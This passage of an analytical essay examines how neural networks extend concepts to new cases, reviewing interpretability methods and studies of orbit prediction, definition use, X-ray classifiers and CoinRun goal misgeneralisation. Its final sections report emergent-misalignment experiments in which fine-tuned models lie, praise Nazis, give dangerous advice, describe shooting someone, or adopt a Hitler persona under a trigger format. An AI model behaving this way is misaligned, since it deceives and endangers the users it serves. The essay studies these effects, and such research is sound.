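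Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that narrow data would give narrow concepts, and that a network trained on everything would have to combine them. But its data would still be limited to what people have recorded, with cameras that respond to the light we can see and microphones built for the sounds we can hear. Satellite images, medical scans and protein measurements would broaden the data a great deal, though people would still have chosen what to measure.

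The less ambitious explanation is still fairly reassuring for designers. Most of the concepts they want a system to learn are human ones, and a system trained on human data will probably learn something close to them. But this reassurance depends on how companies train their systems, not on the structure of the world, so it would be weaker for a system that learned mainly from its own experiments.

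### Limits between physical theories

Physics also poses a difficulty for the idea that all learners converge on a single model. Textbooks often present an old theory as the limit of a new one as some quantity becomes negligible. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that such limits are typically singular, meaning that what happens as the quantity approaches zero differs from what happens when it equals zero.

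A rainbow is an example. Ray optics treats light as lines, and wave optics should turn into ray optics as the wavelength shrinks to zero. Raindrops concentrate sunlight at a particular angle, where ray optics implies infinite brightness. In wave optics the brightness there is finite, and fainter bands appear beside the main bow. For the simplest kind of concentrated light, making the wavelength eight times shorter doubles the peak brightness, so the peak grows without limit as the wavelength approaches zero. The physicist Michael Berry described the bands as "wave fringes decorating ray singularities" because explaining them takes ideas from both theories.

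Newtonian gravity raises a similar problem. Relativity has a single measure that covers distances in both space and time. If we let the speed of light go to infinity, this measure splits into separate measures of time and space. Physicists had to restate Newton's theory in geometrical terms, as Newton–Cartan theory, to describe the limit precisely. Samuel Fletcher showed in 2019 that whether general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity depends on which quantities we want the limit to approximate well.

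If physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, there may be no single ontology for all learners to discover. Even temperature, the standard example of a natural latent, may be less natural than it looks. Entropy depends on how physicists group microscopic states, and the microscopic basis of temperature differs between a gas of molecules and a gas of photons.

The best reply is that natural latents don't require one theory to reduce to another as a whole. The theorem applies to particular observations, and Fletcher's result shows why we have to say which ones. Ray optics and wave optics predict similar positions for a rainbow, so the concept of its position can carry over between them, even though the brightness at its edge can't. A natural latent also doesn't need the same microscopic basis everywhere. In a hot oven, we could work out the temperature from the air or from the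 radiation, using a different function for each. Redundancy requires only that the two functions give the same answer.

This reply seems sufficient to defend the theorem, but it doesn't show that all capable learners will end up with the same model. The theorem guarantees translation wherever natural latents exist, but it doesn't establish how many important concepts are natural latents. A patchwork of theories could contain many local translations without a common ontology that covers them all.

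### Concepts as compressed experience

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a definition of a concept that doesn't assume two agents share a probability distribution. It represents an agent's experience as a string of bits, and a concept as a part of that experience that forms a "determination" with the other parts. A set of strings forms a determination if a short program can recover any one of them from the rest. Formally, K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y, must be close to zero when x is any string in the set and y is all the others. A natural latent has to be recoverable from a single observation, whereas here the program can use all the other parts.

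Many ways of dividing experience meet this requirement, so Hu ranks them by their excess information. If A and B together make up an experience I, the excess is

K(A) + K(B) − K(I),

the number of extra bits it takes to describe the parts separately. A more natural division repeats less. Hu uses "dialectics" for the process by which these divisions change. When new experience arrives, existing concepts compete for it, and the concept that gives the shortest description absorbs it. Concepts can therefore grow, shrink, split or merge, as when astronomers realised that the morning star and the evening star were the same planet. To teach another agent a concept, it may be enough to send a few examples as a "seed". The other agent then reconstructs the rest from its own experience, and a smaller seed requires more computation.

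This gives a rule for revising concepts, which Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't attempt. No program can calculate K exactly, so researchers would have to use compression programs, which give only an upper limit on K. A more serious problem is that the shortest description may not preserve what people valued. For example, doctors could describe patients on ventilators concisely in several ways, but that wouldn't settle when to stop treatment.

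For each stone in a collection where every stone is either green or blue, we can record whether it is green, whether someone observed it before midnight tonight, and whether it is grue. Any two of these answers determine the third, so they form a determination that treats "green" and "grue" alike.

Excess information can distinguish green from grue, but only after midnight. Suppose we then have a thousand green emeralds in random order, half of them first observed before midnight. Listing their colours takes almost no space, because they are all the same, while listing which were observed before midnight takes about a thousand bits. Listing which are grue produces the same list as listing which were observed before midnight. Dividing the experience into grueness and time of observation therefore describes the same thousand bits twice, so colour and time of observation are the more natural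 division. Before midnight, every emerald in the record is green, grue and already observed, so all three lists are equally short and neither division has an advantage.

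## Does a neural network hold its concepts as a formal theory holds its terms?

Beth's theorem and the theorem about natural latents apply to models whose terms someone has specified exactly. A trained network has only weights and activations, and researchers have to work out what in them, if anything, corresponds to a term. If they could find such terms and the rules connecting them, they could work out on paper how the network would treat a kind of case that was missing from its training data. An axiomatic theory allows this because it has four properties:

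- Its consequences hold wherever its axioms do. Newton's laws cover planets, tides and cannonballs alike, so a physicist who accepts them for planets doesn't need another theory for tides.
- Its definitions govern use. A consistent theory that defines "prime" can't prove that a number is prime if the number fails the definition.
- Its terms keep their meaning. In any one interpretation of a theory of mechanics, "mass" refers to the same quantity in every sentence.
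- Its vocabulary is fixed. Everyone who reads the axioms finds the same basic terms in them.

Training doesn't require a network to have any of these properties. It adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. Only experiments can show whether networks have the properties anyway.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

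In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His description predicted their positions very accurately, but it applied only to orbits. Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and a force that also explains tides and falling objects. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

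where G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. The network predicted very well even on solar systems outside the training set, where its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

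They then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. They used the orbits in our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the positions. They scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest had length one, which removes the masses from the problem. The network's predictions were poor, although anyone who knows Newton's law could easily work out the remaining forces, because the force always points towards the Sun and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

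In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find which law the network's predictions implied. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

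A much simpler method that predicts each force from the two most similar labelled cases recovered Newton's law from all five samples. But it was given the true masses, positions and velocities, whereas the network had to infer them from the orbit. A light planet's orbit doesn't reveal its mass, since a planet twice as heavy would follow the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by adding two labelled forces from every test system to the training data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range. Its predictions implied a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is no better than the first network's results.

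The same researchers devised a test that doesn't depend on any particular quantity. They invented many sets of labels that depend only on the state of the system, which for an orbit means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on a hundred examples from each set, then checked its answers on other inputs. If the network extrapolates from the state, each copy should give the same answer for two inputs in the same state, whatever labels it was trained on. The orbit network often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

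They also applied this test to Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white pieces on 64 squares. A transformer trained only on lists of moves predicted a legal next move more than 99% of the time. It scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to different lists of moves that lead to the same board, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A transformer without this training scored 0.71.

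The trained network was worse at distinguishing two boards if they allowed the same legal moves (0.458) than if they allowed different ones (0.625). Its training had only required legal moves, so it could treat boards with the same legal moves as a single case, much as the ideal gas law does with a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. It had still learned something useful about the board, because after fine-tuning on which colour had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network without the earlier training. The low scores therefore mean that the network's concept of the board carries over to new questions less reliably than the rules of Othello would, not that it has no such concept.

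*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the first experiment encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other. In the trained network, the best linear readout of the coordinates accounted for only 86% of their variation. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances precisely, so it can't calculate the force either.

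They trained new transformers on simpler data, a single planet orbiting a sun of fixed mass. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise to make the predictions more stable. The result depended on how many positions the network received. When it received up to a hundred, a probe of its activations could recover 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force. When it received only two, the probe could recover 99.9% for the force and about 90% for the ellipse.

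The mathematics of motion suggests why. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. A network given only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network given a long record of positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

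Both kinds of network learned from the same orbits, and the one that fitted ellipses made better predictions. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore have favored the network whose concept is less useful elsewhere, since the law of force still applies when a planet passes close to a second star and its path is no longer an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based network would work in such unfamiliar cases. They showed that the force can be read from that network's activations, but they didn't repeat the test of adapting the network to new tasks.

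Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The sample was small, and stronger models have since replaced all three. The experiment is interesting mainly because these models learned from large amounts of text about physics, so their training included the law of gravitation.

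### Stating a definition and applying it

A teacher can test whether a student understands haiku by asking for a definition. This works because people misunderstand haiku in predictable ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize the assumption behind such tests in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They define a "keystone" as a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must have the correct interpretation of the concept, f*. If a machine can have interpretations that no person has, it may answer the same questions correctly without having f*. The captioned faces pose the same problem, with the training pictures in the role of the questions.

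Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but the models often failed to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% when asked to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When classifying examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that broke it, and then correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

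A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human baseline. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. This is a good objection to the claim that no human would show such a pattern, though the post also says that people probably wouldn't fail as often as the models did. The post halves all the published failure rates to undo a doubling in the paper, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, so the 40% figures shouldn't be halved.

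The study also measured whether models' answers were consistent. A model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether that item was an example. The two answers conflicted 32% of the time for GPT-4o but only about 1.5% for o3-mini, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This suggests that the inconsistency isn't a permanent feature of language models. In another test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grade was wrong or contradicted its own answer 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o, so its consistency didn't extend to every task. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports a similar gap in arithmetic, where models correctly explained how to compare decimals such as 9.90 and 9.11 but didn't reliably carry out the comparison.

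Newer models do much better on at least one simple test. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that give a word a new meaning and then ask something that depends on it. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the new meaning in the question, both GPT models used the word's usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the stated definition clearly made the difference.

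In Wu and Xiao's tests, supplying a term's definition corrected only about half of the errors on real contracts, whereas it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97% correct on questions with an invented vocabulary. One distribution contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an appendix, and requires the distributor to report any misuse of the Trademarks. When asked about a similar name that isn't on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answers correctly only if it is given the definition. Some of the remaining contract errors may be faults in the answer key, which a model had drafted. Two other models checked a sample of twenty contract questions against the sources, and both accepted the key for only thirteen.

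Wu and Xiao also had DeepSeek V4 Flash write its own definition of each invented usage from general knowledge, then answer with that definition in its context. This corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong, so definitions influence a model's answers even when the definitions are wrong. The best current models seem to apply a definition almost every time if it is short, appears next to the question and concerns a single word. This is a narrower skill than writing a sonnet, and it doesn't show that a definition the model can recite from its training determines its answers elsewhere.

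### Concepts that change during a conversation

Researchers can train a probe to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones. If this direction worked like a term in a formal theory, the probe would classify a given statement the same way wherever the statement appeared.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested this by tracking such directions through conversations. Statements that the model represented as factual at the beginning could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes mostly affected statements related to the conversation, while the representation of general information stayed the same. The paper also tested steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Adding the same multiple of the same direction could have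 very different effects at different points in a conversation.

Such a reversal has at least two possible explanations. The network may have moved its concept of truth to another direction, so that the old probe now measures something else. Or the direction may have kept its meaning, which was never quite "true". In a conversation about a fictional world, for example, it could stand for "true in this story". Logicians could handle the second possibility by adding the context as a variable, making "true" a relation between a statement and a conversation. The concept would then be constant, but different from the one the researchers had in mind. They couldn't have noticed the difference in ordinary conversations, because what is true in the conversation is usually also true in the world.

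Some sensitivity to context is necessary. To follow the contract's definition of "Trademarks", a model has to use the word differently there than in other texts, as people do. A formal theory would avoid the conflict by introducing a second word. Context sensitivity makes concept extrapolation difficult because a probe that works on familiar conversations may fail in an unfamiliar one without any sign. An engineer who relied on the probe to detect false statements would need to retest it in the new setting on statements already known to be true or false.

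### Dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to finding a network's vocabulary, because researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. But the dictionary an autoencoder learns depends partly on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same language model activations, changing only the seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 directions, the runs had only 30% of the directions in common.

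Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in three language models and with several types of autoencoder. The type that penalizes the sum of the weights was more stable than a popular alternative that keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

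Two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock, and every hour is equally common in the data. One autoencoder could learn directions for midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., and represent 9 a.m. as an equal mixture of 6 a.m. and noon. Another could learn 3 a.m., 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., and represent noon as an equal mixture of 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. The second dictionary is the first rotated by three hours, so both have the same total error and penalty, and the training objective doesn't favor either, even though only the second has an item for 9 a.m.

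Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this kind of explanation. In an artificial setting with a known correct answer, autoencoders trained with different random seeds recovered the same planes or other small subspaces, but divided them into different directions. In real language models, the directions that reappeared in most runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable directions each mattered little, and many responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

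This makes the 30% figure less alarming. Two formal theories can have different basic terms and still be equivalent, if each can define the other's terms. Similarly, if two dictionaries divide the same plane differently, we can define each one's directions using the other's. But we can't treat a list of directions as a list of the network's concepts, because whether "nine in the morning" appears on it may depend on the seed. A rare direction with little effect on ordinary text could also matter in a new situation where its trigger is common.

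The vocabulary researchers use can also affect what they find. Early work on Othello networks suggested that they represent the board non-linearly, in a way that no single direction for each square could capture. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then described each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its colour, and found linear directions. We can define each vocabulary in terms of the other. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is Black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is White's turn. This has the same form as the definition of "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen", except that the network's basic terms seem to be the ones people find less obvious.

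### Causal abstraction

People don't meet the standard of a formal theory either. They gave contradictory verdicts on the catoblepas, and engineers use "hard" for several different properties. A formal description can also be useful without being exact. The ideal gas law is useful even though no real gas obeys it perfectly. Researchers who describe networks formally can therefore aim for a simple, testable model that is approximately right about part of a network's computation, rather than a complete theory.

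Causal abstraction is a precise version of this idea. It needs a network, a formal model with a few named variables, and an alignment map τ, which turns the network's activations into values of those variables. Researchers make a change in the network and the matching change in the formal model. The formal model is an abstraction of the network if, for every change on an agreed list,

τ(network after the change) = formal model after the matching change.

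Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a + b + c. It might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. Both methods give the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the answers which one the network uses. Suppose they think a certain direction in the middle of the network carries a + b. To test this, they run the network on 4 + 5 + 8 and record the activation along that direction. Then they run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the activation along that direction with the recorded one.

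If the direction carries a + b, the network has 9 in place of 3, so it should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the direction carries b + c, the network has 13 in place of 5, so it should answer 1 + 13 = 14. If the network doesn't use the direction at all, the answer should still be 6. Researchers can repeat this with many pairs of sums and measure how often the formal model predicts the result. This is stronger evidence than a probe, which only shows that the information is present.

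The choice of examples still matters. Suppose we want to know whether a direction in the face classifier carries the expression or the caption. If we take its activation from a gloomy face marked "sad" and insert it while the network processes a smiling face marked "happy", the answer should change to unhappy in either case. If we instead take the activation from a gloomy face marked "happy", the answer should change only if the direction carries the expression. Swaps between the original training pictures can't distinguish the two possibilities, because expression and caption always match in those pictures.

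The alignment map is a more serious problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. If different inputs always produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations and then calculate the value of the algorithm's variable itself, so the network only provides a label for each input. Putnam made a similar point in his argument about cats and cherries, that almost any interpretation will fit if nothing restricts how we assign it.

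Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which read each variable from a direction or a small set of directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, which rests on a separate hypothesis that networks store their concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without that hypothesis, we have no principled way to trade off the map's complexity against its fit. Like natural properties in Lewis's theory of meaning, the restriction excludes contrived interpretations that the data alone would allow.

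*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach and reviews the evidence for linearity. It reports that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn clearly non-linear representations when they have to repeat sequences of symbols. But it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a variable that affects the output. Some concepts need several dimensions, as the time of day did in the clock example. The evidence reasonably supports starting with linear maps, although researchers who mostly search for linear representations are likely to miss other kinds.

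The same work points out that the choice of map is connected to the choice of changes that count as evidence. One safeguard is to choose a simple kind of map and a list of swaps in advance, find the best map of that kind using some of the examples, and test it on others. A complicated map that has only memorised the first set should then fail on the second. This safeguard works if later cases are like those in the test, but concept extrapolation can't assume that they are.

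### From a list of concepts to a new case

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a network interpretable to a person if running the network and translating its output into the person's terms always gives the same result as translating the input and letting the person work out the answer. Checking that the translation holds for every input is usually impossible, since even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰.

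Their solution is to find a small set of concepts that keeps all the information relevant to the answer. If two inputs have the same concept values, checking one also covers the other. This can make the task manageable, but how much relevant information the concepts keep depends on which inputs occur. For the original captioned faces, a single yes-or-no concept is enough because the face and the caption always agree. It is no longer enough when a gloomy face marked "happy" appears. The assumption that makes the check manageable can therefore fail just when the concept splinters.

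Suppose a network was trained on hospital records from before ventilators, and researchers want to predict whether it will classify a brain-dead patient with a beating heart as alive. They use a sparse autoencoder to extract a list of its concepts. Heartbeat and brain activity always stopped together in the training records, so the list may have one item for both. If it has separate items, it still doesn't include the rule for combining them, and the training records don't determine that rule. The researchers could try to recover the rule from the network's weights, but they would also have to assume that each direction keeps its meaning in records that mention ventilators. The experiments on conversations give good reason to doubt that assumption.

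They can still learn a lot about how the network handles the old records. For example, they could copy the heartbeat activation from a run on the record of a patient whose heart has stopped, insert it into a run on a healthy patient's record, and see whether the answer changes. If it does in 95 of 100 such swaps, "the network's answer depends on this direction" is a good approximate description for records of that kind, and they can examine the five exceptions for other influences. If the answer never changes, they can reject the description. Engineers use most formal models this way, within a tested range and with a known error.

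Such a description can also help researchers choose which new cases to test first. If the direction responds to both heartbeat and brain activity, they need records in which the two differ. They can write a few by hand and run the network on them, without waiting for the first real patient. They will then see what the network does with those records, but they will have to repeat the swaps on them before they can say that it does so for the same reason as before.

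## How do trained systems extend concepts to cases unlike their training data?

The most direct way to find out how a network extends a concept is to test it on cases where features that used to occur together no longer do. A well-known example involves collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat them by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays of the condition also show a drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without drains.

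The researchers measured how often the network gave an X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. The network scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and only 0.77 for those without a drain. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Hospitals most need to find the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

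This network seems to have used both the lung and the drain, because a system that looked only for drains would do no better than chance on patients without them. Calling it a chest-drain detector, as people sometimes do, therefore overstates the result. Some of the gap could also arise because small collapses often need no drain and are harder to see. But the system in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020), which locates the lungs first, performed about equally well with and without drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other, and that the difference was no longer significant once both groups had the same proportion of drains.

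### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the coin was then moved to random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a different goal.

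A success rate alone can hide a system's failure to extend the intended concept. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that after the coin was moved, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't look for the coin and kept moving right after passing it, so it mostly collected coins that happened to be in its way.

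Each level also ended in a wall, so the agent may have learned to reach the wall rather than to get the coin or go to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a second component used in training to estimate future reward, had generalized differently from the same rewards. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and in a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

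In another experiment, the same researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape, so this was a mistake only if the designers meant shape.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewarded only opening chests. Each chest required a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless.

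### Emergent misalignment

Language models can apply a narrow lesson from fine-tuning too broadly. We might expect them to recognise it as narrow because, unlike a CoinRun agent trained only on its game, they have already learned a great deal about code and ethics. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model afterwards sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

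The training data fit both a narrow reading, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests". GPT-4o partly followed the broad one. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). The 6% figure is the better estimate of how far the behaviour spread.

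Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in their tests. Since the second control contained the same insecure code, the misalignment from the original dataset seemed to depend on what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

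Later experiments make this second control less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they worded the questions like the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% of GPT-4o's. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a much smaller model gave misaligned answers at least as often after educational training (4.5% to 8.0%) as after ordinary insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

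### Which models show it

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described confronting the person with a gun and then shooting them.

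A model counted as misaligned if its completions were significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. When the training data contained reckless medical advice instead, all twelve became misaligned. This is less surprising, because several test questions were about safety and harm, which are also the subject of medical advice.

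Larger models tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The correlation for code comes mainly from the few models with more than 200 billion parameters. If the pattern holds, having more knowledge doesn't make a model better at applying what it learns from narrow training only to similar cases.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect in newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B. These are still small compared with the leading commercial systems of 2026, which none of these studies fine-tuned. The size of the effect also depends on the format of the data. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as programming exercises and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

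### Ninety facts about one person

The group that discovered emergent misalignment later studied narrow facts that lead to odd generalisations. Dubiński and colleagues describe one experiment in which the group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, one question asked for the assistant's favourite composer, and the answer was Wagner. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The training set also contained 3,000 ordinary examples that didn't use this format.

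The model behaved normally and gave its name as ChatGPT unless a question used the special format. In that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned.

The model was trained on ninety answers that each fit many people, such as a liking for Wagner, but together identify Hitler. Its earlier training had already covered him, so it could supply opinions that none of the examples mentioned. A person who read the list would probably identify him too. But the examples also fit a narrower rule, which is to give these answers to these questions and otherwise remain the usual assistant, so they did not require the model to adopt the rest of Hitler's character.

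### Why the broad reading is easier to learn

Turner and colleagues made emergent misalignment easier to study by creating datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports recommendations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues then argued that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to the training task, as Li and colleagues report. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution with only narrow misalignment. They found no strong run that fit the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Such a solution may still exist, but ordinary training doesn't seem to reach it easily.

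Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why fine-tuning a model on a narrow task affects its other behaviour. On the inference account, the model treats bad answers as evidence about the sort of author who would write them, and what it infers about the author affects everything it writes. On the accumulation account, fine-tuning changes whichever internal features help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour. The inference account predicts that the connection between subjects exists before fine-tuning.

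Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B by having it read identical answers after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The activations differed along similar directions in four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

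This is good evidence that the broad reading uses something the model had already learned. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment didn't distinguish between the two readings. It also used only one fairly small model.

Although the broad reading is easier, models don't always learn it first, and the order varies even when the final behaviour is similar. In the runs where insecure code led to misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, at the last checkpoint before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect misalignment. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned only 38.6% of the task. In one run on insecure code, the model became less truthful before it had made any measurable progress on the task.

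Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a surprisingly regular relationship between narrow and broad learning. They fine-tuned five models from different families with many different settings, and measured how often each model gave unsafe answers in the subject it had trained on and in other subjects. If p is the rate in the training subject and q the rate in another, then approximately

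Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose the slope β is 0.5 and another subject has a rate of 16% when the training subject has 50%. Raising the training subject's rate to 84% then raises the other one to about 31%.

For each pair of subjects, the different models lay close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so a model that learned less of the broad behaviour also learned less of the narrow one. Excessive flattery spread even further than unsafe advice. A model trained to flatter people who asked legal questions flattered people about as often on other subjects. The models didn't always lie near the same line, though. When they were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, the slope was only 0.16 for one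 model, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four.

Li and colleagues object to describing this as the model adopting an evil persona. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and used the original model's activations to measure how far each one was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that data got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

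They also compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no such pattern on average, with a correlation of −0.08. But the four models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the lowest was about the same as that of its fine-tuned counterpart, so the contrast is less clear than it appears from the averages.

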